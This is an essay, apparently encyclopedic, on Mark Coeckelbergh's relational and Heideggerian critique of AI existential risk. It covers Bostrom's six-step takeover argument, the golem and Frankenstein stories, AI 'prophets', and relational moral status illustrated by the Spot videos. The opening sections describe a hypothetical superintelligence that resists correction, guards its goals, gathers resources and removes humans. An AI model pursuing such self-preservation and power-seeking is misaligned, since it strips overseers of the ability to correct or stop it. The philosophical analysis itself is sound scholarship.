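# Mark Coeckelbergh's relational and Heideggerian critique of AI existential risk

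## The existential-risk argument and the ideas Coeckelbergh brings to it

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI will cause human extinction or permanently and drastically reduce humanity's future prospects. In the best-known version, a superintelligence, a hypothetical AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain, escapes its builders' control. Mark Coeckelbergh, a Belgian philosopher of technology at the University of Vienna, argues that thinking about AI should not centre on this fear. Much of his critique draws on the German philosopher Martin Heidegger (1889–1976), who held that the danger of technology does not lie in machines.

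The term "existential risk" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who in *Existential Risks* applied it to any risk whose bad outcome would annihilate "Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically reduce its potential. His wording does not mention human beings and leaves room for non-human successors. Most discussion of existential risk from AI, however, is about human extinction.

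### The argument in six steps

Authors state the argument in different ways, but most versions need something like the following steps.

1. People will build a machine that is better than they are at designing intelligent machines.
2. That machine can design a better one, which can design a better one again, until the result is a superintelligence.
3. A superintelligence could have almost any final aim, and its builders may fail to give it one that suits human beings.
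4. Whatever its aim, it will usually do better by staying in operation, keeping that aim unchanged and gathering resources.
5. A superintelligence with an unsuitable aim therefore has reason to resist correction, and enough ability to succeed, so humans lose control of it.
6. It then uses for its own ends what humans need in order to live, or removes humans as an obstacle, and the outcome is an existential catastrophe.

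The first two steps go back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow. He already saw that controlling such a machine could be difficult. In a passage that the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge quotes in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Good calls the machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to control it.

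Good's definition guarantees that each machine can improve on the last, but not by enough to produce an explosion. If every generation added half the gain of the one before, the endless series would add only twice the first gain, and progress would level off. So step 2 also needs the claim that the gains do not shrink too fast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* points to another assumption. Bostrom and the futurist Ray Kurzweil seem to treat intelligence as a single scale on which any two agents could be ranked, and neither discusses this at any length. However, the literature includes routes to superintelligence other than self-improvement. The same entry lists the complete emulation of a human brain on a computer, biological paths, and networks and organisations.

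Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, supplies two theses for steps 3 and 4. The orthogonality thesis is that how intelligent an agent is puts almost no limit, in principle, on what its final goal could be, a final goal being one that the agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, so a highly intelligent machine could have calculating the decimals of pi as its only final goal. A long tradition associated with Kant holds instead that greater rationality brings a better grasp of morality. Bostrom replies that he need not settle this dispute, because even if moral facts exist and move every fully rational agent that understands them, a machine might be superb at planning and still lack the faculty needed to understand them.

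Bostrom presents this as a claim about what is possible. It implies that a superintelligence's intelligence does not guarantee a good aim, but not that its aim will be bad. The rest of step 3 depends on how hard it is to build in the right aim. Bostrom judges that a machine that values only the digits of pi is probably technically easier to make than one that values human welfare.

The second thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, becoming more intelligent, improving technology, and acquiring resources. The pi machine illustrates most of them. It will calculate fewer digits if someone switches it off or gives it another goal, and more if it has more computers. Giving a machine a modest goal does not obviously help. A machine told to make 32 paperclips could keep using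 resources to check and recheck its count, as long as it had nothing better to do and the checking used up nothing it valued. Human beings are possible threats to the machine and, Bostrom adds in a footnote, they "certainly constitute physical resources". He also warns against taking comfort from good behaviour, because a machine may cooperate only as long as cooperation yields more digits.

However, a machine that faces rivals of similar power, or that lacks an easy way to acquire resources, may have no reason to expand, and Bostrom admits that strategic considerations among several superintelligences are poorly understood. He phrases his conclusion cautiously, saying that one cannot "blithely assume" that such a machine would leave human interests alone.

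That caution matters for any critic, because the case for attending to existential risk does not need a high probability. Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, argues that on many theories of value even a small reduction in existential risk has enormous expected value (value weighted by its probability). Suppose that ten billion people are yet to be born. Removing a one-in-a-million chance of extinction would then save ten thousand of them on average, and the figure grows with the length of the future one hopes for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reaches a weaker conclusion from similar premises, that even someone who thinks superintelligence very unlikely has reason to discuss the risk, since they may be wrong. A critic who wants to make existential risk less central to the subject therefore has to do more than call it improbable.

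In this debate, the control problem is how to keep a highly capable AI from acting against human wishes, and alignment means making an AI's aims and conduct match what people intend or value. The two overlap, but a perfectly obedient machine could still do harm if its owner asked for the wrong thing, as King Midas did when he wished that all he touched would turn to gold. How hard control would be depends a good deal on the speed of step 2, since a slow rise would give people time to notice and correct mistakes.

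### Coeckelbergh's work

Both tasks start from the same picture, in which humans and a machine are on opposite sides and the question is which will be in charge. Coeckelbergh has spent much of his career questioning pictures of this kind. According to the University of Vienna's *Mark Coeckelbergh* page, he has been Professor of Philosophy of Media and Technology there since 2015. From 2018 he sat on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, whose guidelines for "trustworthy AI" include human oversight among their seven requirements. The United Nations' *Panel Members* page lists him on its 40-member scientific panel on AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa co-chair. Four of his books show how his critique developed. *Growing Moral Relations* (2012) is about how people come to grant moral standing to other beings,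 including robots. *AI Ethics* (2020) is a short introduction to the field, and *The Political Philosophy of AI* (2022) brings to it older questions about freedom, justice, democracy and power. *Artificial Religion: On AI, Myth, and Power* (2026) is about the stories people tell about AI.

### Heidegger on technology

Heidegger is a compromised source because he supported Nazism, and the authorities barred him from teaching after the war. He is also difficult, but the parts of his thought that matter here can be explained fairly plainly.

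The earliest of these ideas is being-in-the-world, from *Being and Time* (1927). Heidegger argued that people exist from the first in a web of tools, tasks and other people, and that detached observation comes later. Philosophers had often described a person instead as a mind that looks out at separate objects and then wonders how to reach them. To a carpenter at work, a hammer is from the start something for driving nails, which fix boards for a house in which somebody will live. The carpenter doesn't first perceive a wooden rod with a metal end and then assign it a purpose. The hammer becomes a bare object with properties only when it breaks or when someone stops to weigh it. If Heidegger is right, "humans versus machines" is also a late abstraction, made by people whose lives and purposes already involve technology.

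The example also illustrates Heidegger's distinction between the ontic and the ontological. Ontic questions are about particular things, such as how heavy this hammer is or whether it is broken. Ontological questions are about how things show up at all, whether as tools, bare objects or something else. If an employer uses a program to sort job applications, whether it rejects qualified women more often than qualified men is an ontic question, which can be answered by counting. The ontological matter is that applicants appear to the employer as scores to be ranked before anybody has met them. The line is not always so easy to draw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Martin Heidegger* quotes Heidegger calling the distinction "completely obscure" only a few years after *Being and Time*.

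Heidegger's later account of technology is ontological. *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954) begins with the ordinary view that technology is a human activity and a means to an end. Heidegger grants that this is correct, even of jet aircraft and power stations. But he argues that it leads people to think only about using technology properly and staying in command of it, and that this "will to mastery" grows more urgent the more technology threatens to slip out of control. This remark, written more than half a century before the control problem had its present name, is where his essay comes closest to the argument about AI.

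Heidegger thinks the ordinary view misses that technology is a way of revealing, by which he means a way in which things come to appear as this or that. Older crafts revealed things too. A silversmith brings a chalice into view out of the silver, the shape and the rite for which people will use it. A windmill turns when the wind blows, but it does not store the wind's energy. Modern technology, by contrast, reveals things by making demands on them. A mining district appears as a deposit of coal, and the coal appears as stored heat, ready to make steam for a factory.

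Heidegger's main example is a hydroelectric plant on the Rhine. The plant makes the river supply water pressure, which turns turbines that drive the machines that generate current, and a network of cables stands ready to send the current wherever someone orders it. An old wooden bridge joined the banks and left the river as it was, whereas the plant has made the river one of its components. The river is now a supplier of water power because that is what the plant requires. Heidegger allows that it may still be a river in a landscape, but only as a sight on call for the tour groups that the holiday industry sends to inspect it.

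He calls things that appear in this way standing reserve, meaning stock kept ready for use. An airliner waiting on a runway is standing reserve because every part of it has to be ready for take-off. Enframing (*Gestell*) is his name for the modern way of revealing, in which everything appears as something to be ordered and used. It is not a machine or a class of machines, nor is it simply a decision people have made. A forester may walk the same paths as his grandfather, but he and the timber he measures both serve the paper industry's demand for cellulose, whether he knows it or not.

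This is why Heidegger writes that "What is dangerous is not technology." The essay mentions atomic energy and its destructive use, but he claims that lethal machines are not the threat "in the first instance", because a different harm has already happened. People who see everything as stock come close to being stock themselves, as the phrase "human resources" suggests, while imagining themselves lords of the earth. They also lose sight of every other way of seeing, until nobody notices that ordering is only one of several. Better control of the machines would not solve this, because the wish to order and secure everything is part of the problem.

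The superintelligence in Bostrom's paper, which treats matter, energy and human bodies as inputs to a calculation of pi, would be enframing taken to its limit. But this resemblance is not evidence against any of the six steps. A machine could perfectly embody the modern attitude and still kill people, and an ontological diagnosis does not make an ontic event less likely. The two accounts also fit together poorly. Heidegger considers Hegel's definition of the machine as an autonomous tool and replies that, seen as standing reserve, the machine is "completely unautonomous". In his account, humans do the ordering or are drawn into it. It has no obvious place for the machine in steps 4 to 6, which does the ordering itself.

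The essay may change how readers respond to the fear. Iain Thomson, in *Heidegger on Technology's Danger and Promise in the Age of AI* (2025), recalls Heidegger's contrast between fear, which has an object such as an approaching bear, and anxiety, which has none but can attach to many. Thomson thinks the present alarm about technology gives people something important to think about, but that they will see it only if they step back, at least briefly, from the demand to regain control immediately. His own history of the nuclear age somewhat complicates this advice, because the fear in that case had a very definite object. He credits the recognition that the arms race had brought humanity to the edge of "literal extinction" with helping to push states towards not using the weapons.

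Philosophers of technology have argued for decades over how much of Heidegger's approach to keep. Li and Hu describe one camp that studies particular technologies and another that accuses the first of being stuck at the ontic level, and they judge that the debate has produced little. Coeckelbergh wants to work at both the ontic and the ontological level. In *(How) Do Artefacts Have Politics?*, Longo and Coeckelbergh (2026) argue that political analysis has focused too much on separate artefacts and their immediate social effects, and they reconstruct an ontological approach from the work of the political theorist Langdon Winner. But Coeckelbergh can hardly accept all of Heidegger's view. Heidegger held that human activity can never directly counter the danger, and he looked, without much confidence, to reflection and art. Coeckelbergh advises the European Commission and the United Nations,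 so he evidently expects more from politics.

Coeckelbergh's critique of existential risk has three parts. He reads superintelligence as an inherited religious and Romantic story about creatures that surpass or destroy their makers. He holds that moral status, which an entity has when others owe it moral consideration for its own sake, arises in relations and the practices around them, so we cannot determine it from a machine's properties alone. Finally, he prioritizes AI's political and social harms, many of which already exist, over a future loss of control.

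## Superintelligence as a religious and Romantic story

In the second chapter of *AI Ethics*, Coeckelbergh (2020) argues that present-day talk of superintelligence continues a tradition of stories about artificial creatures that began long before computers. Some of the old stories express a fear that the creature will turn on its maker, and others a wish to escape the body and death. Coeckelbergh presents transhumanism, the movement to use technology to take humans beyond their biological limits, as the modern form of that wish.

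### The golem, the monster and the upload

In *Mark Coeckelbergh, AI Ethics, Mit Press, 2021*, a review of the book, Santoni de Sio (2021) names the golem and Frankenstein as the chapter's examples of technology that goes out of control. In Jewish legend, a golem is a clay figure that a learned man brings to life as a servant. In the version that Jacob Grimm published in 1808, the golem grows every day, until one owner can no longer reach its forehead to rub out the letter that keeps it alive. He orders it to pull off his boots, erases the letter as it bends down, and dies under the falling clay. Erasing the letter is an off switch that the owner can no longer use safely, so the story does resemble the control problem.

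Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) belongs to Romanticism, the movement in European art and thought that reacted against the cold reason and the factories of its time. But Shelley also drew on the research of her day, as Coeckelbergh points out in a passage reproduced in *Excerpts from Coeckelbergh on Ai Ethics*, so the novel isn't simply hostile to science. Electricity, then very new, brings the corpse to life, and the book refers to magnetism and anatomy at a time when thinkers were debating what life is.

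Coeckelbergh then notes that in Jewish and Christian thought God is transcendent, standing above the world and not depending on it. Christians also believe that God enters the world, for example through Christ. Coeckelbergh argues that AI stories in the manner of *Frankenstein* keep the gap between creator and creation and offer little hope of bridging it. In these stories humans have taken God's place, and their creation confronts them as something wholly separate. This is a religious form of the "humans versus machines" picture that Coeckelbergh rejects on philosophical grounds.

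The argument for existential risk resembles *Frankenstein* less closely than it seems to, however. Shelley's creature kills because its maker abandons it and everyone else drives it away. Bostrom's machine that calculates the digits of pi has no grievance, and would use human bodies as it would use any other matter. Someone who had learned to fear AI from *Frankenstein* would expect resentment, but the argument for existential risk does not depend on it.

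The wish to escape death is older still. In the Mesopotamian *Epic of Gilgamesh*, a king whose friend has died searches for immortality, and a snake steals the plant that would have made him young again. Plato thought the body hinders the soul and material things are imperfect copies of timeless forms. The Gnostics, religious groups of the first centuries CE, went further and regarded the material world as a prison from which knowledge could free the spirit. According to Santoni de Sio, Coeckelbergh connects both Plato and the Gnostics to the dream of an AI that abstracts "pure forms from the messy material world".

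The clearest modern case is mind uploading, which means copying the pattern of a person's brain into a computer so that the person can live on without the original body. In *Vulnerable Cyborgs* (2011), Coeckelbergh had already called many such ideas Gnostic because they promise that people will rise out of matter into a non-material life. The paper's quotations from Kurzweil complicate this reading, since he writes that an uploaded mind "will need a body" and promises virtual bodies and others built with nanotechnology. Coeckelbergh also notes that Bostrom often speaks of longer life rather than immortality.

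In the last chapter of *AI Ethics*, Coeckelbergh draws a warning from this history. The political theorist Hannah Arendt opened *The Human Condition* (1958) with the launch of the first satellite and the relief some people expressed at a first step away from their imprisonment on Earth. Santoni de Sio reports that Coeckelbergh takes up her worry that scientific dreams alienate people from the life they actually have. Coeckelbergh writes that AI can help unless it becomes an "alienation machine", a means to leave the Earth and "deny our vulnerable, bodily, earthly, and dependent existential condition".

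This applies well to people who hope to upload themselves or move to Mars, but much less to someone who fears that AI will kill everyone and wants people to go on living in their bodies on Earth. Coeckelbergh can reply that the two groups overlap. Bostrom, for example, helped found the transhumanist movement's main association, and his definition of existential risk allows for nonhuman successors. But a person can accept steps 1 to 6 of the argument and still find transhumanism repellent.

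### AI's prophets

In *Artificial Religion*, Coeckelbergh (2026) moves from particular stories to what he calls the cultural "grammar" of AI, the religious patterns of thought and existential hopes that still shape Western technology, often unnoticed. The metaphor broadens his claim. Speakers can follow a grammar without being able to state its rules, so an engineer could follow a religious pattern without believing in God or having heard of the golem. This also makes the claim harder to test, because an engineer's denial is only weak evidence against it.

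Coeckelbergh traces AI both to Western religious culture and to universal human aspirations, and these explanations compete to some extent. If people everywhere want to escape death, the wish need not come from Western religion. The story of Gilgamesh, which is older than the Bible, better supports the universal explanation.

In *Prophetic memory*, Lagerkvist, Scheuer and Coeckelbergh (2026) look for religious patterns in the books, interviews and Twitter posts of people who were prominent in the international press in 2023, reading them alongside biblical texts. Lagerkvist is a media scholar and Scheuer a scholar of the Hebrew Bible. The people studied include Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI; Elon Musk; the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton; Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligence for many years; and the historian Yuval Noah Harari. *Prophetic memory* argues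 that such people re-enact, mostly without meaning to, a role that Western audiences know from the biblical prophets, and that this role gives their forecasts authority.

The best parallel is between Harari's *Nexus* (2024) and the Book of Jeremiah. Harari warns that AI, if people mishandle it, might extinguish "the light of consciousness itself" and leave the universe in darkness. Jeremiah looks up from a ruined land to heavens that "had no light", which reverses the creation of light in Genesis. Harari also leaves some hope that humans will stay in charge, which Lagerkvist and colleagues connect to the passage in Genesis that gives humans dominion over the Earth.

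Other parallels are thin. When Altman is asked about business opportunities, he talks about what "we'll see in the coming years", and Lagerkvist and colleagues compare this to the Hebrew words for a prophet that mean "seer". They concede that the phrase may seem commonplace, but argue that its significance depends on who uses it. Harari denies being a prophet, and they reply that Amos does too in the Book of Amos. If accepting the role and refusing it both count as prophetic, it is hard to see what Harari could have said that would count against their thesis.

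The sampling has a similar weakness, which Lagerkvist and colleagues partly acknowledge. They searched for material that combined AI with words such as "apocalypse" and "end times", and chose texts that displayed the rhetoric they wanted to study. They do not claim to cover the field. Their readings can therefore show that some AI figures talk like prophets, but not how many do, or whether they do it more than climate scientists or economists.

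Lagerkvist and colleagues compare the mixture of doom and salvation in Altman's statements to biblical prophecy. In February 2022 he wrote that people could cure all diseases and colonise space, and in May 2023 he signed a public statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Biblical prophets also combined threat and promise, and even a prophet of doom was partly reassuring, since his presence meant that people might still avert the disaster. When the prophet also runs the company that builds the AI, his warning becomes a reason to trust him with it. Lagerkvist and colleagues add that these stories seem to attract investment in AI rather than deter it. Their evidence is that companies kept investing while their leaders issued warnings, but this could also have happened if the stories had no effect on investors.

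### Risk as part of existence

Coeckelbergh's objection to the dream of escape depends on his view of risk. Risk assessors usually multiply the size of a possible loss by its probability and look for ways to reduce the result. Bostrom treats extinction this way when he weighs the value of making it slightly less probable. In *Human Being @ Risk*, Coeckelbergh (2013) objects that the standard approaches separate humans from their world, as if risks were external things that sometimes hit us. He holds that we are "always already beings-at-risk". This existential vulnerability, or exposure to harm, is in his view part of human existence, not a defect to be removed.

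The idea comes mainly from the early Heidegger's account of being-in-the-world. Pieter Lemmens (2014), who reviewed the book, explains that Coeckelbergh locates risk in the relation between a person and the world, not in objective facts alone or in the person's perceptions. Caring about somebody, for instance, means being open to losing them. In *Vulnerable Cyborgs*, Coeckelbergh mentions the Stoics, who tried to protect themselves by not caring about external things, and concludes that a truly invulnerable being would have to exist in absolute isolation.

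In Coeckelbergh's view, technology cannot free us from vulnerability because it only changes the form our vulnerability takes. Antibiotics cure infections but also lead to resistant bacteria. Every new technology gives people new Achilles' heels. He therefore asks which changes in our vulnerability we want, rather than how to become safe. *Human Being @ Risk* is thus about what philosophers of existence mean by "existential." *The Existential Roots of Existential Risk* criticizes writers on existential risk for never discussing this meaning and using the word only as a label for danger to all of humanity.

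The two ideas of risk are compatible, since a woman who accepts that she is mortal still looks before she crosses the road. Coeckelbergh at one point denies that technology can reduce vulnerability overall, arguing that for every disease medicine defeats, at least one new disease escapes it. But counting diseases is a poor way to measure vulnerability. Far fewer children die before their fifth birthday than two centuries ago, despite any new diseases. He is more convincing when he allows that people could become less vulnerable in particular areas, as long as they watch for new vulnerabilities elsewhere.

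Extinction is also an odd case for this theory, because it ends vulnerable beings rather than transforming their vulnerability. Coeckelbergh seems to have accepted the possibility in 2011, when he borrowed Bostrom's term and listed a superintelligence that "could take over and annihilate humankind" among the dangers that enhanced humans would still face. His own question gives a reason to worry about it. Whoever builds such a machine may relieve people of many ordinary troubles but expose them to one they would not survive, and those people may well not want the exchange.

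### Is alignment a case of enframing?

Lemmens was surprised that a book so indebted to Heidegger, and so concerned with the dangers of technology, left out enframing, which the later Heidegger called *the* danger. A year later, Gunkel (2015), in *Better Living Through Technology*, commented on an essay in which Coeckelbergh had argued that technology already shapes how people are vulnerable. Gunkel contrasted this argument with Stephen Hawking's and Elon Musk's warnings about AI, which treat the machine as an alien threat from outside. He called Coeckelbergh's change of perspective Heideggerian and used enframing to explain it. Coeckelbergh (2015), in *Hacking Technological Practices and the Vulnerability of the Modern Hero*, replied that he "basically" agreed.

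In the same reply, Coeckelbergh discusses another commentator, Hub Zwart, who had compared humans and their technology to Hegel's master and slave, where the master comes to depend on the slave's work. This story is very close to the control problem, and Coeckelbergh acknowledges that it suits robots well, since they begin as servants and people fear they will become masters. But he objects that the story starts with two separate parties, whereas humans have used tools from the beginning. He suggests that it is perhaps "typically modern" that technologies and their risks appear to us as external things or agents.

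He does not mention alignment there, so any comparison of it with enframing has to be a reconstruction. Roughly, the argument would be that alignment researchers want to secure a machine's conduct in advance, so that people can use it without fear. To do this, they have to turn human values into something a machine can process. AI companies, for example, pay people to rank a model's answers and then train the model on the rankings, so that human judgement itself becomes standing reserve. When the control proves insufficient, researchers try to improve it, which is the pattern Heidegger saw in the will to mastery.

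This treats every wish for control as the same. *A new control problem* (Nyholm, 2022), which is not about Heidegger, distinguishes several kinds of control. Control over a thing can mean that it follows one's values or instructions, that one understands it, that one can monitor it, that one can intervene, or that one can change or stop it. A person can have more of one kind and less of another, and someone who wants a reliable way to stop a machine need not want to command it in everything. Nyholm adds that the value of control depends on who controls what. Control over another person is usually bad in itself, and even where control is good, one can want too much of it. Self-control, however, may be good in itself and not only for its results.

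Nyholm then argues that some AI systems may be extensions of the people or organisations that use them. If so, controlling them is a kind of self-control, and a military unit that cannot control its AI weapons has failed to control itself. Coeckelbergh's own premises support a similar conclusion. If humans and their technologies were never separate, limits on AI are limits people place on their own conduct, and such self-restraint is nearly the opposite of a will to mastery.

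The charge of enframing therefore fits the hope for a superintelligence so well controlled that humans can safely order anything from it, but it hardly fits people who want nobody to build one, since they are asking for something to be left unmade. Even where the charge is fair, it doesn't follow that anyone should abandon the safeguards. For example, a hospital should still monitor its patients' hearts even if it has the fault, which Heidegger would have recognised, of regarding those patients as occupied beds.

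### Does the ancestry matter?

Even if Coeckelbergh is right about where the story comes from, its origins do not make the forecast false. Robert Oppenheimer gave the first atomic bomb test a religious name, Trinity, but the name had no bearing on whether the bomb would work. No golem or prophet appears in the six steps of the argument for existential risk, and a machine that fulfilled those steps would kill people regardless of the myths about it.

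Some of the people who first stated the control problem knew the old stories well. The mathematician Norbert Wiener called one of his books *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964). In 1960, in a passage that Nyholm quotes, he had warned that when people cannot interfere with a machine they must be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". Whether that advice is sound depends on machines and purposes, so Wiener could have been right even if he had taken the idea from a legend.

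Lagerkvist and colleagues come close to conceding this. At the end of their paper they recall that in the Hebrew Bible, a false prophet speaks for the wrong god, speaks for the right one without a commission, or makes predictions that fail. They conclude that the true prophets of AI will be known only once their predictions come true. At least one of Altman's predictions has. In 2022 he said that experts who expected language models never to add to human knowledge would turn out to be wrong, and such models have since found new results in mathematics. Predictions of human extinction can't be confirmed this way, because nobody would be alive to see them come true.

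Coeckelbergh's defenders can answer that his reading explains why the story persuades people and whom it empowers, and was never meant to refute the forecast. This is a fair answer. If audiences find the end of the world convincing because they have heard the plot before, the number of people convinced is poor evidence that it is coming. There is also reason to be wary when the executives who issue the warnings offer themselves as the rescuers. But a company can profit from a danger that is real, and doubters have inherited stories too, such as that science always leads to progress or that no machine can rival a human mind. Explaining a belief this way lowers confidence in it only if the people who hold it lack good reasons, and finding that out requires examining their reasons.

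Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) did this for the academic literature, in a review of the tacit assumptions behind existential risk from AI. In September 2024 they searched the journal databases Scopus and Web of Science for articles that combined AI with terms such as "existential risk" and "human extinction". They found 233 articles and kept 81 after removing duplicates and those that did not focus on the subject. At least two of the three authors read each of the 81 using a common coding sheet.

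Bareis and colleagues found that many of the articles present AI as a rival to human beings, and that a considerable proportion define a dangerous AI by its consciousness, sentience or autonomy without explaining how a machine would acquire them. Precise-looking numbers are very common. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, for example, speculate that AI agents built on language models could reduce the likelihood of catastrophe from misaligned AI to about 0.05%. Bareis and colleagues think such figures make guesses look objective. Almost no article discusses the chips, money, infrastructure or politics that AI development depends on. Bareis and colleagues also found in some articles an "almost messianic confidence" that machines will equal or surpass humans, which is at least consistent with Coeckelbergh's reading.

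Some of these findings damage the argument more than others. The emphasis on consciousness is a fault in those articles, but Bostrom's version needs only a machine that is good at planning. The neglect of chips and money is more serious, because step 2 requires each improvement to lead quickly to the next, and shortages could slow that down. The philosopher David Thorstad, one of the few exceptions in the sample, argues in detail that physical limits on hardware and the declining productivity of research make sustained explosive growth an extraordinary claim, which needs extraordinary evidence.

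The review covers only English-language articles in two databases, while much of the debate takes place in books and blogs, as Bareis and colleagues acknowledge. They use words like "many" and "almost no" without saying how many of the 81 articles have a given fault. Their search also predates two years of rapid progress in AI. They nevertheless conclude that these futures are better described as "wishful worries" than as plausible paths that policymakers must prioritise. That goes beyond their evidence, since people can argue badly for something that is true. To show that the forecast is implausible, a critic has to dispute one of its steps, as Thorstad does.

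## Moral status as a relation

The second part of Coeckelbergh's critique is about how a being comes to count morally. Frankenstein's creature illustrates the question. It can speak, reason and suffer, but almost everyone who sees it drives it away, and only a blind old man receives it kindly. Most philosophers would say the others made a mistake, because the creature had whatever it takes to matter morally and they failed to notice. Coeckelbergh thinks this diagnosis, though humane, relies on a misleading picture of moral status (or moral standing, as he often calls it).

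### The properties approach

Coeckelbergh calls the usual method the properties approach. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, restate the version from *Growing Moral Relations* as a syllogism:

1. Having property P is enough to give any entity moral status S.
2. A particular entity, E, has P.
3. So E has S.

Peter Singer, who defends animals on utilitarian grounds, takes P to be the capacity to suffer. Tom Regan, who defends their rights, takes it to be "being subject of a life". The argument is valid whichever of them is right, but it doesn't show that a robot without consciousness lacks moral status. Even if consciousness is sufficient for moral status, the robot might qualify in some other way. Excluding it requires the stronger premise that only conscious beings have moral status.

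In *The Moral Standing of Machines*, Coeckelbergh (2013) doubts both premises. Nobody can simply look up which P is the right one, and people who felt sure of their answer have wrongly excluded slaves, women and animals. It is also hard to establish that E has P, because nobody can observe another being's consciousness directly.

These doubts are weaker than they look. The history of exclusion may even support basing moral status on properties, since a natural explanation of why slavery was wrong is that enslaved people could suffer and reason all along. Jac Swart (2013), in a review of *Growing Moral Relations*, points out that arguments from properties helped to free slaves and protect animals. He adds that any theory is hard to apply, and that a relational one must explain how we know that a significant relationship exists. Coeckelbergh came to accept Steve Torrance's criticism that the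 demand for certainty about other minds belongs to the Cartesian thinking that Coeckelbergh wants to leave behind.

His deeper objection is to the position from which the philosopher judges. The properties approach requires someone to stand back from a being, consider only its morally relevant features and assign it a place. In a passage from *Growing Moral Relations* that Swart quotes, Coeckelbergh compares this "moral scientist" to the modern scientist who forces nature to reveal herself. The comparison recalls Heidegger's enframing, though the moral scientist demands a verdict rather than energy. The sociologist Ted Benton, in his own review of the book, describes the charge as one of "god-like authority". Coeckelbergh thinks that keeping this distance is a moral choice and that it makes exclusion easier.

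Benton objects that if we want to treat an animal properly, we should do our best to find out how it sees the world and what harms it, through patient observation and sometimes experiment. People regularly do this with animals they live with, so wanting to know a being's properties need not come from coldness towards it.

### How a being comes to count

Coeckelbergh's alternative has two steps, the first of which is to look at how an entity appears to people who deal with it. His 2010 paper *Robot Rights?* already described humans and robots as "relational entities whose identity depends on their relations with other entities". In *The Moral Standing of Machines*, he rejects turning this into a new syllogism with a relation in place of P, because the same doubts would return, such as how anyone would know which relations matter.

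Coeckelbergh turns instead to the relation between the person who grants moral status and the being that receives it. A care robot may appear as a machine to an engineer and as a pet to the old woman who strokes it every evening. He denies that the engineer's view is automatically correct. Some ways of seeing may be better than others, he says, but people have to judge this in particular situations and can't settle it with a prior theory of what robots are. In his view, moral status arises from people's dealings with a being and doesn't exist beforehand.

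The second step is the main argument of *Growing Moral Relations*, and Coeckelbergh calls it transcendental, in Kant's sense. A transcendental argument starts from something that happens and works back to the conditions that must already hold for it to be possible. For example, pushing a carved piece of wood across a board can be checkmate only where people already play chess. Coeckelbergh likewise asks what conditions must hold before anyone can see a being as someone she owes something to. The book's abstract lists linguistic, social, bodily, technological, religious and historical conditions.

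Calling a robot "it" or "she" already takes a position on its moral status. In a nursing home, staff and other residents may encourage an old woman's attachment to Paro, a robot in the shape of a baby seal, or make her ashamed of it. Bodies also affect moral status because people respond to a cry or a wound before they think about it. Industrial farming presents pigs as raw material, so few people ever meet one as an individual. History matters too. Coeckelbergh blames Descartes for sharply dividing human souls from bodies, animals and machines, which leaves modern people with no respectable way to describe a robot that seems more than a thing.

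So nobody can change a being's moral status by decree or by publishing a good argument. Relations have to grow, as the book's title suggests, and moral thinking changes along with them. Benton finds this too slow because our problems with each other and with the rest of nature are urgent.

Coeckelbergh takes from Heidegger the claim that people are already involved with things and with one another before they reflect, which applies being-in-the-world to ethics. His emphasis on language comes from Wittgenstein, who held that words get their meaning from use in shared activities, or "language games", which belong to a whole form of life. Coeckelbergh argues that having a form of life also means having a body.

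Coeckelbergh later drew on Emmanuel Levinas, the French philosopher who argued that ethics comes before any theory of what exists. For Levinas, another person's face makes a demand on me before I have classified that person. In a 2013 review of the book, Gunkel regretted that it left out Levinas, whose thinking was so close to its claim that relations come before the things related. Coeckelbergh took up the suggestion that year, with two changes. He left open whether animals or robots could have a face, which Levinas had reserved for human beings, and he also wanted to include the wider relations that surround any meeting between an "I" and a "you".

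### Kicking Spot

In 2015 Boston Dynamics released videos of its robots, including a four-legged one called Spot. In the videos, people hit and pushed the robots to demonstrate their balance (Küster, Swiderska and Gunkel 2020, *I Saw It on YouTube!*). Spot staggered and recovered, as its designers had intended, but many viewers felt sorry for it. *Why Care About Robots?* (Coeckelbergh 2018) quotes some of their comments, including "Poor Spot!" and "Kicking a dog, even a robot dog, just seems wrong".

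If P is the capacity to suffer, the viewers were mistaken, because Spot feels nothing. P could also be a less demanding standard, such as interactivity, autonomy and adaptability, which Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed as criteria for moral agency. Spot might then qualify, but Coeckelbergh thinks most people would find those properties insufficient.

Another way to support the viewers is to consider the character of the person who kicks. Kant held that a man who shoots his dog because it can no longer earn him a living does not wrong the dog, but damages the humane qualities he needs in dealing with people. The robot ethicist Kate Darling extends this argument to robots. Coeckelbergh thinks a version based on character is probably the strongest ethical argument against mistreating robots, since it doesn't depend on disputed evidence that cruelty to machines leads to cruelty to people.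 But the argument concerns only the person who kicks, not Spot. It also hardly fits this case, because an engineer who shoves a robot to test its balance isn't necessarily crueller than one who crashes a car to test its seat belts.

Coeckelbergh starts from viewers' sympathy for the machine and asks what made it possible. The machine has four legs and a dog's name, it stumbles like an animal, and its viewers live in a culture where dogs are part of the family and people who kick them are considered brutes. Experiments support this part of the account. Darling had people name and play with Pleo, a robot dinosaur, and then told them to torture and kill it. Most hesitated. In another of her experiments, people told to smash small insect-like robots hesitated significantly more when the experimenters had given the robot a name or a lifelike backstory.

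In the second experiment, the named and unnamed robots were the same kind of machine, but a sentence or two of fiction changed how people treated them. Coeckelbergh concludes that, descriptively, a robot's moral standing depends on how people talk about it. This is true of the standing that people grant, but it doesn't settle whether they owe the robot anything. Few would say that an experimenter creates a duty to a robot by inventing a backstory for it.

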